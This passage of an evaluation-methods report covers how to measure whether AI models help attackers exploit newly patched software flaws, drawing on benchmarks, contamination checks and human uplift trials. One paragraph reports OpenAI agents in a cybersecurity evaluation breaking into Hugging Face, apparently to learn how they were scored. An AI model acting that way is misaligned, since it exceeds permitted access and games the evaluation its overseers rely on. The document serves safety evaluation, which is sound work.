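Limits on time and money can change a result as much as the choice of model does. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of a 300-task sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Fang and colleagues' agent succeeded in 40% of single runs, but exploited 87% of the flaws at least once in five runs. The five-run rate is more relevant if the attacker can retry unnoticed, and the single-run rate if a failed attempt would alert the target. Four agent programs running GPT-4.1 each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of CyberGym's tasks, but an attacker could try all four, which together solved 18.4%.

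For an N-day, the time limit should be based on the patch gap. If most targets will update by day 11 and the test starts from day 3, both groups should get eight days. Tests with human participants may need a shorter limit, but it should be the same for both groups.

The spending limit depends on the attacker's budget and requires a realistic price for human work. Fang and colleagues' agent cost $3.52 a run, or $8.80 per success. They compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming 30 minutes' work at $50 an hour. At the same rate, the five hours that Wang and colleagues cite for reproducing a known flaw would cost $250. Neither price is wrong, since the flaws were of different kinds, but the tenfold range is a good reason to time real people rather than assume a figure.

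### A two-by-two design

A single comparison with and without the model gives the uplift. It doesn't show how large that uplift is next to the protection that secrecy was providing, which is what a finder who withheld the details would want to know. For that, the evaluator needs to vary the materials too, which makes four conditions:

| | Public materials | Full materials |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | p(without, public) | p(without, full) |
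| With the model | p(with, public) | p(with, full) |

The public materials are those on the list for the chosen date. The full materials add the withheld details, such as the closed bug report and the triggering input. If success means producing a working exploit, the full materials should leave out any finished one, since anyone could otherwise succeed by copying it. The "without the model" condition uses the chosen comparison tools, which have to be the same in both columns.

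Three quantities follow:

> uplift under public materials = p(with, public) − p(without, public)
>
> value of the withheld details = p(without, full) − p(without, public)
>
> ratio = uplift under public materials / value of the withheld details

The value of the withheld details is how much better an unaided attacker would do if the finder had published everything, so it measures how much secrecy protects. The ratio is the share of that protection that the model removes. This report proposes the ratio, which is not an established measure.

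In an example with invented numbers, 200 attackers of similar skill try to build an exploit for the browser flaw within eight days, with 50 in each condition.

| | Public materials | Full materials |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5 of 50 (10%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| With the model | 15 of 50 (30%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

The uplift is 30 − 10 = 20 points, and the value of the withheld details is 50 − 10 = 40 points. The ratio is 20 / 40 = 0.5, so the model restores half of the success that attackers lose when the details are withheld.

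Among attackers who have the model, the withheld details still make a difference of 66 − 30 = 36 points, nearly as much as before, so the ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that withholding has become half as useful. A developer choosing a refusal policy should look at the ratio, and a finder deciding whether to keep the details private should look at the 36-point difference. The fourth condition is worth running because it is needed to calculate that difference, even though the ratio doesn't use it.

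The ratio is also much less precise than it looks. With 50 attackers in each condition, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The ratio of the gain from the model to the gain from full materials is useless when the denominator is close to zero. This happens with experts, who may learn all they need from the patch. If 60% of them succeed with public materials, 62% with full materials and 66% with the model, the ratio is 6 / 2 = 3, although the model has made little difference. In a small sample, the denominator could easily be zero or negative, which would make the ratio meaningless.

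Testing novices can cause the same problem for a different reason. Suppose 1% succeed with public materials and 3% with full materials, because a bug report is of little use to someone who can't understand it. If the model raises success to 31%, its gain is 30 percentage points, compared with 2 from the full materials, so the ratio is 15. The model's uplift is large and real, but comparing it with the gain from the withheld details isn't informative, because lacking those details wasn't what stopped the novices.

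A ratio above one means that the model helps more than publication would have. The model may still have worked out only some of the withheld details, or none, because skill and speed also raise success and the ratio compares only the size of the two effects. To learn whether a model recovers the details, the evaluator has to examine its output, as Xiao and colleagues did with the Firefox patches.

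A model with a low ratio can still give attackers serious uplift. A model that adds 20 points where the withheld details would add 80 has a ratio of 0.25, while one that adds 4 points where the details would add 5 has a ratio of 0.8. The first is probably more dangerous. Evaluators should always publish both differences in points, and should add the ratio only when the value of the withheld details is clearly above zero.

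### What CyberGym's four levels measure

CyberGym is the main precedent for varying the materials on purpose. GPT-4.1's full results at its four levels were:

| Level | What the agent gets | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code | 3.5% | |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | 9.4% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | Also the crash trace | 13.1% | 3.7 points |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | 17.1% | 4.0 points |

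How much each piece of information helps depends on what the agent already has. The patch adds 4.0 points for an agent that already has the crash trace, which shows where the program failed. Someone without the trace, like the browser user on day three, might gain more from the patch, because it would be the only information showing where the bug is in the code. CyberGym stores the description, trace and patch as separate files, so an evaluator could run this missing condition by leaving out the trace.

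The descriptions also give more detail than many real advisories. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the message the developer attached to the fix, and dropped tasks whose message did not give the approximate location and cause. Google's line about the WebShare flaw gives the component and the type of error, but not the cause. Level 1 is therefore probably too easy to represent an attacker who has only Google's advisory.

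These gains show how much each piece of information helps GPT-4.1, which is useful to a finder choosing what to withhold from people who use GPT-4.1. They don't measure uplift, because CyberGym fills only the "with the model" row of the two-by-two table. Suppose skilled people without a model could reproduce 5% of the vulnerabilities at level 3. An agent that reproduces 17.1% would then be a real help to an attacker. If those people could reproduce 60%, an attacker who could hire one of them would gain little from the agent working alone. GPT-4.1's four scores would be the same in both cases.

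The best-known early result has no human comparison group either. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of the 15 flaws when it had the CVE description and 7% when it didn't. The 80-point difference shows how much the description helped that agent, though it can easily be mistaken for evidence of how dangerous GPT-4 was. Without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those. The models are long out of date, so the figures are now of historical interest.

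Later benchmarks have copied the method. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) modelled its levels on CyberGym's. At successive levels, an agent attacking a web application gets only the site's address, then the pages that contain flaws, then the type of each flaw. With more concrete hints, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on these attacks, and from 31.7% to 46.3% on tasks that start inside a company network. Liu and colleagues kept the prompts and budgets the same for all six systems, which is good practice, but again they tested only AI systems. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards and varies how much information the agent gets, so the tasks range from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a named one.

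### CyberGym in late 2026

GPT-4.1's scores at the four levels still illustrate the method, but newer models score higher. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June, the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached 85.3% in November. These scores leave at most about 18 points for the trace and the patch to add, so CyberGym now reveals little about how much that information helps a leading model. Harder tasks, such as building a full exploit, still leave room for extra information to raise scores.

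The 85.3% comes from Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, who also found problems with the benchmark. CyberGym's pass rule relies on the difference between the unpatched and patched programs, so Ding and Wu checked whether the description, the patch and both program versions concern the flaw in the original crash report. In 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%), at least one did not.

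In 205 of these, the "patched" version still contained a flaw matching the description, so an agent could trigger the described flaw and still fail because its input crashed both versions. In another 110, the description and the patch concerned the same flaw, but it was not the one in the crash report. The remaining 23 had either a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

Agents can also pass by accident. One task tests a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3 triggered a different flaw in another part of the library, and its input passed because the patched version also included a separate fix for that flaw. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes had triggered the wrong flaw and that 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Without these 99, the score falls to 78.8%.

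An AI model made many of these judgments, and nobody has independently checked its verdicts, so the 78.8% is an estimate. The errors also go in both directions, since 20 inputs that appeared to trigger the right flaw failed because they crashed both versions. A drop of 6.6 points wouldn't change the overall assessment of GLM-5.3.

These errors could distort the comparison between levels even more. When the description covers the wrong flaw, level 1 measures the effect of incorrect information. At level 3, in the 110 mismatched tasks, the agent gets a crash trace for one flaw and a patch for another. GPT-4.1's gains of 4 to 6 points are small enough for such errors to matter, though nobody has rerun the four levels on corrected tasks. An evaluator building a two-by-two test should check every item by hand before using it, which is feasible for 20 flaws but hardly for 1,507.

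### Contamination

A model's training data may include later materials even if the evaluator removes them from the agent's folder, a problem researchers call contamination. For example, if Google makes the bug report public in August and a model's training data runs to October, that data may include the triggering input. A test in November that gives the model only the materials available in June would then overstate what the model could have done in June.

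Contamination can also distort the comparison between models. An older model whose training data ended in May can't have seen the report on the flaw. If a newer model has seen it, part of that model's apparent advantage comes from memory, which wouldn't help with a flaw patched three days ago. People can be contaminated too, so anyone who has already read about the flaw should not take part.

Wang and colleagues tested for contamination by dividing the tasks at each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends:

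| Model | Flaws disclosed before the cutoff | Flaws disclosed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has no strong effect. That looks right for three of the models. The result for GPT-4.1 is less clear, because its success rate fell by about four points, with a simple 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8. With only eight successes after the cutoff, the test could have missed a large effect. However, when GPT-4.1 had only the code, it reproduced 5 of the 142 later flaws (3.5%), the same as its rate for all the tasks.

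The test has other weaknesses. The later tasks may be easier, which would hide the effect of memory. GLM-5.3 passed 92.1% of the 139 tasks that Wang and colleagues added from more recent data, compared with 84.6% of the rest. A fix can also appear in public code before the official disclosure date, so some flaws disclosed after a model's training cutoff may still be in its training data. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so nobody can repeat the test on models with later cutoffs, including the current ones.

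Fang and colleagues made a similar check. Eleven of their 15 flaws came after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of those 11 (82%). This would be good evidence against memorization if the agent had not been able to search the web during the test, where it might have found what it had not seen in training.

The better solution is to keep collecting new flaws. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that its models had seen the older vulnerabilities in the test, so it built a second version using 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that date from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version.

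These drops are alarmingly large, but they don't measure contamination alone. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's rules, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. Sol also kept hitting a 300-step limit, and scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Even so, 39.0% is a better starting point than 100% for estimating uplift on a newly patched browser flaw.

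Any test can also include a quick check for whether the model has memorized a flaw. The evaluator gives the model the CVE number and product name, with no code, patch or internet access, and asks for the input that triggers the flaw. If the flaw is complicated, a correct answer almost certainly comes from memory, and the evaluator should drop that flaw from the test. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the flaw, because it may remember something useful once it sees the code.

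### Storing the withheld details

The full-materials conditions require the evaluator to hold details that someone is deliberately keeping private. Details of old flaws are safe to store because most machines have the patch, but they may be in the models' training data. Using new flaws avoids that problem, but a leak would be dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to run the tests with public materials soon after the patch is released, and those with full materials once most users have updated but before the finder publishes the details. The evaluator needs the finder's permission either way.

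The withheld details should never be on a machine that the agent can reach. In Ding and Wu's test, the agent could send inputs to a server and learn whether they crashed the unpatched program. The server ran the final input on the patched version, which the agent never saw, only after the agent had finished. This separation has to hold even when a capable agent tries to get around it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has since put strict controls on its evaluations, and that it monitors all use of Astra-based models that involves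 tools, with staff on call who can stop a run.

Giving a model the full materials can leak them. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company may keep a copy of the prompt and could train its next model on it. The evaluator should therefore run the model locally or get a written agreement that the provider will neither store the data nor train on it.

The remaining risk is that someone with access leaks the details. Trenchant kept its code on an isolated network, but a manager still carried it out on a portable drive. Evaluators should encrypt the details, give access to as few people as possible, log every time someone opens a file, and delete everything on an agreed date. They can also publish a hash of the list of materials before the test begins, as Anthropic does with its findings, to prove later that they did not change the list after seeing the results.

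## Comparing people with and without a model

Filling in the "without the model" row of the two-by-two table requires people who attempt an attack without the model's help, and few cybersecurity studies have included them. Aguirre and colleagues at RAND included such a group in the trial they ran for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026.

### RAND's trial

The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a whole attack. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

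The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were chatbots, so participants had to carry out the advice themselves. Because the control groups had no AI, the trial doesn't show what GPT-5 adds for an attacker who already has o3.

Participants with AI completed the easiest chain more often, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the gains in completion were generally not statistically significant and could plausibly be due to chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

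Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but helped less with the rest of the attack. Most of the difficulty in working from a browser patch comes later, so help with the early steps may never lead to a working exploit.

The trial's 2.2-fold speed-up for novices compares only the people who finished a challenge. If AI helped some weaker participants to finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, while similar people in the control group would have failed and been left out of the calculation. The 2.2 figure may therefore be too low. A better measure is the share of all participants who have finished by each hour, which also shows how many would finish before a patch deadline.

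Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed them down, so the same models without safeguards would probably have given more uplift. Developers can't use the 18-point uplift to show that refusals are unnecessary, because refusals may have helped keep it that low.

### What a non-significant result can rule out

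"Not statistically significant" is easy to misread as "no effect". The range of effects that fit the data is more useful.

With invented figures:

Among novices who attempt the easiest chain, 18 of 40 succeed with AI and 11 of 40 without it. The uplift is 45% − 27.5% = 17.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −3 to 38 points.

The best estimate of the gain is 17.5 points. The result rules out a gain of 50 points and makes it unlikely that AI seriously hurts novices' performance. It is consistent with no gain, but also with a gain of 35 points, which would be alarming.

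A trial this small would often miss a real effect. If AI truly raised success from 27.5% to 45%, a trial with 40 novices in each group would get a significant result only about 38% of the time. This percentage is the trial's statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Reaching 80% here would take about 115 novices in each group. Detecting a gain from 50% to 55% would take over 1,500 people in each group. Among the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000.

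Comparing two groups' gains requires even more participants than measuring one group's gain. Based on RAND's figures, novices seem to have gained 13 points more than technical participants, but with 40 people in each of four groups, the 95% interval around that difference would extend roughly 30 points in either direction. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence.

The harder chains are more informative about large effects, because almost nobody completed them. If 1 of 78 people succeeded with AI and none of 79 without it, the true success rate with AI is very unlikely to be above 7%. AI is therefore very unlikely to have added more than 7 percentage points for these participants in eight hours. But it could still have multiplied their chances. A rise from 0.1% to 2% would be twentyfold, yet too small to detect in a trial this size.

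When few participants finish a task, researchers can also measure how far each one got. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices in which only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the main sequence of tasks. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. A cyber trial could likewise record whether each participant found the changed code, explained the flaw, triggered a crash and produced a working exploit.

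But an attacker who completes only three of those four steps has no exploit, so measures of progress can only supplement the final result. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For an N-day, a skilled person's bottleneck is probably the last step.

### The same challenges with an AI agent

In April 2026, RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model run commands on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved all of them using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and intervened only a little, to deal with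 frozen processes.

This seems to contradict a trial in which people with AI nearly always failed the harder chains. But almost everything except the challenges had changed:

| | Aguirre and colleagues | Sperisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tool | Chatbots | An agent that runs commands itself |
| What the person did | Asked questions and carried out the attack | Gave the task and dealt with frozen processes |
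| Time | Eight hours per participant | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Harder challenges | Nearly everyone failed | The agent solved them all |

In the trial, a novice could get good advice and still fail by typing the wrong command, misreading an error or giving up. An agent does most of that work itself, reading the error, changing the command and trying again, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

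The two studies can't separate the improvement due to the newer models from the improvement due to the agent. RAND could help separate them by running Opus 4.1, one of the trial's models, inside Claude Code, and by giving new participants Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. If Opus 4.1 also solves the challenges as an agent, the trial mostly measured how hard it is for people to use a chatbot.

Subtracting the results of the trial's control group from the agent's perfect record would give an uplift close to 100 points on the harder chains. The true figure is probably large, but this subtraction assumes that a novice would have done what RAND's researchers did. The researchers could recognise a frozen process and knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice might stop the agent too early, or never install it. Sperisen and colleagues limit their claim to people who can install Claude Code, and add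 that chatbots can help with that. A small trial in which novices use the agent would show how much it helps them, at fairly low cost, because detecting an effect this large takes few participants.

RAND observed that one model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same target. Evaluators should restore the target to a clean copy before every run, or the second model's result will include some of the first model's work.

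### What information the challenges provided

Sperisen and colleagues call the challenges capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the attacker must reach a known goal in a prepared system. These tasks have no real disclosure history, because no vendor has published an advisory and a patch while keeping the triggering input in a closed bug report. The organisers know the solution, but that is different from a finder withholding part of an otherwise public record.

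Challenges built on well-known flaws and those built on flaws the organisers wrote both differ from the browser user's position. If the flaw is a well-known one in real software, both groups may be able to find a public exploit, so they have nearly full materials. If the organisers wrote the flaw, nothing about it is online, so both groups have less material than they would on day three of a real patch.

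Both RAND studies therefore mainly measured skill and speed. The trial tested whether chatbots make people better attackers, and the follow-up tested whether an agent can replace human skill altogether. The studies provide little evidence on whether a model can recover a withheld detail.

This limits one of the follow-up's conclusions. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. They argue that novices used to depend on code from more skilled programmers even for known vulnerabilities, and that Claude Code can now write and run that code on demand. Their argument is convincing for flaws whose exploitation is well documented, but exploiting a newly patched browser flaw also requires working out the missing input and turning it into an exploit, which the challenges did not test.

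A trial could include this by using a real N-day and running all four conditions of the two-by-two design with people, but it would need about twice as many participants.

### Professional testers with an agent

By November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues had run a trial in which people used an agent, reported in *Beyond Automation* (2026). They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to report weaknesses, and matched them into 20 pairs by experience. In each pair, one person chosen at random got the agent Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other had no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same network.

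Experts scored each security finding from 1 to 8 points by severity. The AI group averaged 65.95 points and the control group 26.75, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Participants could reach only the network's outer zone at first. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI later had findings on machines beyond that zone, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

The uplift was 65% − 15% = 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 24 to 76. Forty people were enough to detect an effect this large. Matching people of similar experience also helped in comparing scores, because it removed some of the variation unrelated to AI. Most participants had at least sustained experience of independent testing, so the result counts against the idea that only novices gain much from AI. However, the highest individual score, 158 points, went to someone working without AI.

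Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network alone, with the same time budget. It scored 76 points, more than the average person with AI, but found nothing on the internal machines. It kept working on one web application in the outer zone, while a participant whose agent had stalled on the same application told it to try another and got further. The person seems to add nothing to the score but was essential for reaching the internal network, which is a better measure of what an attacker wants. However, the agent was run alone only once.

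Every uplift trial should include such a run. In a biology trial that also had novices using chatbots, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that the models alone often did better than novices who were using them. An attacker can leave an agent to work alone if that gives better results, so a fairer estimate of uplift is:

> uplift = the higher of p(person with model) and p(model alone) − p(person alone)

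The main weakness of Yu and colleagues' study is that it used a single network. Twelve of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal machines got in through the same finance application. Without that application, the uplift could have been much smaller. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that no one with AI managed to exploit. The interval from 24 to 76 points allows for chance differences between people, but not for differences between networks.

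In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, statistical significance depended on the analysis. The estimate of 0.88 extra steps was significant across 101 attempts. A second analysis compared effects across the eight tasks and estimated a 59% chance that a person given AI-written code would outperform one without it. Its 95% interval, 46% to 72%, included the 50% expected if the code made no difference. Adding more people would not fully resolve this uncertainty, because conclusions about attacks in general need more tasks.

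Yu and colleagues withheld facts about a target, which no advisory or patch would have revealed, rather than the kind of details a vulnerability's finder withholds. Participants knew only an entry address and which systems they could attack, so they had to discover the network's layout and flaws, as a real intruder would. To check whether the model already knew the scenario, the researchers asked it six questions about hidden details, and it answered none correctly.

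### Control groups that use AI anyway

One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, because a patient in the control group probably can't obtain the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If a share *c* of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, the trial finds only part of the true uplift:

> measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

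If the true uplift is 20 points and a quarter of the control group cheats, the trial will find 15 points on average.

Hong and colleagues dealt with this by blocking AI services on the laptops they gave participants and on the network. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues also suggest an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to cheating without a penalty. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, so Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves it out.

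Stricter controls can also make the measured uplift too high. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing and found that 95% had used AI tools for it in the past year. The respondents were volunteers, nearly all in China, but if the figure is even roughly right, a professional without AI is now working in an unfamiliar way. Someone who has relied on an agent for a year may do worse without it than they would have in 2022. The control group's results would then understate what people could do before AI. They are also a poor measure of what attackers can do today, which is a reason to add a third group that uses the best model already available.

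Participants also inevitably know which group they are in. People without AI may stop trying because they expect to fail, which increases the measured uplift. The people who score the results don't need to know who had AI.

### Models that change during the study

Developers often update a model without changing its name. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while one study was being planned, the same model began to refuse much more often, and the earlier version was no longer available. This could also happen during a long trial such as RAND's, which lasted five months. If participants in September and January get different versions, the result averages across versions that were never available at the same time.

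The best protection against the model changing mid-trial is a promise from the developer to keep a fixed version available until the trial ends. A downloadable model is simpler, because the evaluator can keep a copy. If neither is possible, the evaluator should record the version at each session and spread both groups' sessions evenly over the study period.

Even a perfectly stable trial is soon out of date, as RAND's follow-up showed. Repeating it with new people is slow and expensive, but old transcripts can help. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. A cyber evaluator could save each question from a trial and put it to every new model. The answers would show when a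 new trial is needed, though not what participants would have done with better advice.

### Participants who aren't attackers

Researchers can't recruit ransomware gangs, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and stop after eight hours. A criminal who expects a large payment might continue for a week or hire someone for the difficult part. Bonuses for success make participants more persistent, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

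Participants also vary in their skill with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used it, and much more for the same person after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning the groups. That reduces the differences between participants but doesn't make them experienced users, so a trial may underestimate how much the same model will help attackers a year later.

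In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a minimum and maximum level of education for "non-expert" participants so that researchers can't choose a convenient definition afterwards. They also argue for fixing the threshold for dangerous uplift before the study begins. A cyber trial could likewise set a range of programming experience for non-experts and decide in advance how large a gain, in percentage points, would count as dangerous.

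Their study also had some participants work first without the model and then with it. Testing the same person twice removes much of the variation between people, so a trial needs fewer participants. When the task is writing an exploit, however, participants would use what they learned in the first attempt on the second. The evaluator should use a different flaw of similar difficulty for each attempt and have half the participants start with the model.

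### Tasks that differ from real attacks

An artificial task can show whether a model replaces a skill that real attacks need. The cybersecurity researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed therefore went a little too far in asking, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But every trial tests only a few attack routes, and a model that gives no help with those may help a great deal with another.

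Prepared systems are also becoming too easy for agents. Sperisen and colleagues warned in June 2026 that capture-the-flag tasks were close to saturation, where every good model gets full marks and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the UK institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

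Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Tests with defenders are much more expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, but they could give a considerably different estimate of uplift. In Yu and colleagues' study, the AI group made 505 attempts against systems outside the permitted area, and the control group made 8. Nobody was defending the network, so these attempts didn't get anyone shut out, but a competent security team might have noticed them and blocked the attacker.

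## Testing whether a model can recover details left out of a patch

The trials with people mostly measured skill and speed, on challenges that had no patch or closed bug report. The best evidence on whether a model can recover the details a bug's finder withholds comes from tests in which a model works alone, starting from a patch.

### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Comparing the old and new versions of a program shows which parts changed, and the flaw was probably in one of them. The change also tends to show what was wrong. Suppose an update to a picture viewer adds a line that rejects any picture more than 10,000 pixels wide. A reader can infer that wider pictures were dangerous, and that viewers without the update still accept them. But the new line doesn't show how an attacker could use an oversized picture to take control of the machine.

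Real updates are harder to read because developers bundle security fixes with other changes. In *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real flaws, the median update changed 1,003 lines of source code in about 30 files. Companies such as Microsoft also ship compiled programs, which lack most of the names and comments that help people read code. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on the compiled versions of 20 Ubuntu security updates, with no advisory, source code or internet access. The agent found the repaired function in 10 of them. In six of its failures, the software used to compare the old and new versions had missed that function or ranked it too low for the agent to see. The agent never produced a crash, but it could choose only from a short list of safe tests.

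By Maiffret's account, attackers were already comparing patched files in 2001, so the difficulty of this work, rather than secrecy about the patch, kept people who updated late fairly safe. Few attackers could do it, and those few often needed days or weeks for each flaw. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

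Xiao and colleagues ran the closest existing test of recovery from restricted information.

| | 18 Firefox patches | 21 Windows kernel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | The code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after the fix | The old and new compiled files, public function names, a machine-made reconstruction of the old code, a list of differences between functions, and Microsoft's advisory |
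| Withheld | The regression test, the advisory text, the reporter's triggering input and the rest of the private bug record | The source code and anything else that was not public on patch day |
| Internet access | None | None |

The Windows materials match what an attacker has on the day of the patch. The Firefox materials are closer to what an attacker has when a fix appears in Mozilla's public code, before the release and the advisory. They leave out slightly too much even for that stage, because a real attacker would also have the regression test if Mozilla had published it with the fix.

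Each model had three attempts at each flaw. A Firefox proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version and not the patched one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach, again only on the old version. On Windows, the grading system rebuilt each submitted program and ran it from an ordinary user account on a fresh virtual machine. A proof of concept had to crash Windows, and an exploit had to give the ordinary account full control. Another model then reran the submissions to catch cheating and crashes caused by other flaws.

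| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox proofs of concept | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox exploits | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows proofs of concept | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows exploits | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Among the older models, Opus 4.5 produced only two Firefox proofs of concept. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 Windows proofs of concept and no exploits. The models therefore differed much more in building exploits than in finding the triggering input, at least on Windows. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built most parts of a Windows exploit but couldn't combine them.

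In these counts, a model succeeds if any of its three attempts does. That is fair for an N-day, since an attacker can retry in private on another copy of the software, but a less reliable model will usually need more attempts. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview found the triggering input every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for one each.

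Mythos Preview produced its first Windows proof of concept in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. These times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, with work on every flaw starting at once, so an attacker who worked through them one by one would take much longer.

The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost roughly $2,200 in API credits, or about $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. If the $15,700 covers the attempts on all 21 flaws, an attacker targeting one particular flaw would pay about $750 for a 38% chance of success.

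Human labour probably costs more than the model, but not overwhelmingly more. Ablon and Bogart's team took a median of 22 days to write an exploit. At eight hours a day and the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed, that comes to $8,800, though exploit specialists surely charge more. The larger saving is in time, because the model took hours and the team took weeks.

### Why eight exploits are not yet an uplift

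In the two-by-two design, these results belong in the cell for attackers who have both the model and the public materials. Xiao and colleagues had no human group, so they have no baseline to subtract. For comparison, they mention the WannaCry worm, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and the Citrix Bleed flaw, for which a public exploit took about two weeks to appear in 2023.

Those cases concern different flaws and different events. WannaCry's 59 days is the time from the patch to the worm's spread, and its makers used a leaked US National Security Agency exploit that was older than the patch. Mandiant's 25 N-days are a better comparison, but they show when attackers exploited a flaw and leave out earlier failed attempts.

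A matched expert group would work on the same 21 Windows flaws with the same materials as the model. Suppose one expert works on each flaw, and seven have a working exploit by day 11, when Autopatch forces a restart. The model has eight exploits, so its uplift at that deadline is 38% − 33% = 5 percentage points. If the model had all eight by day two and no expert had finished by then, its uplift on day two would be 38 points. Because the uplift depends on the deadline, a useful trial has to record when each expert finishes.

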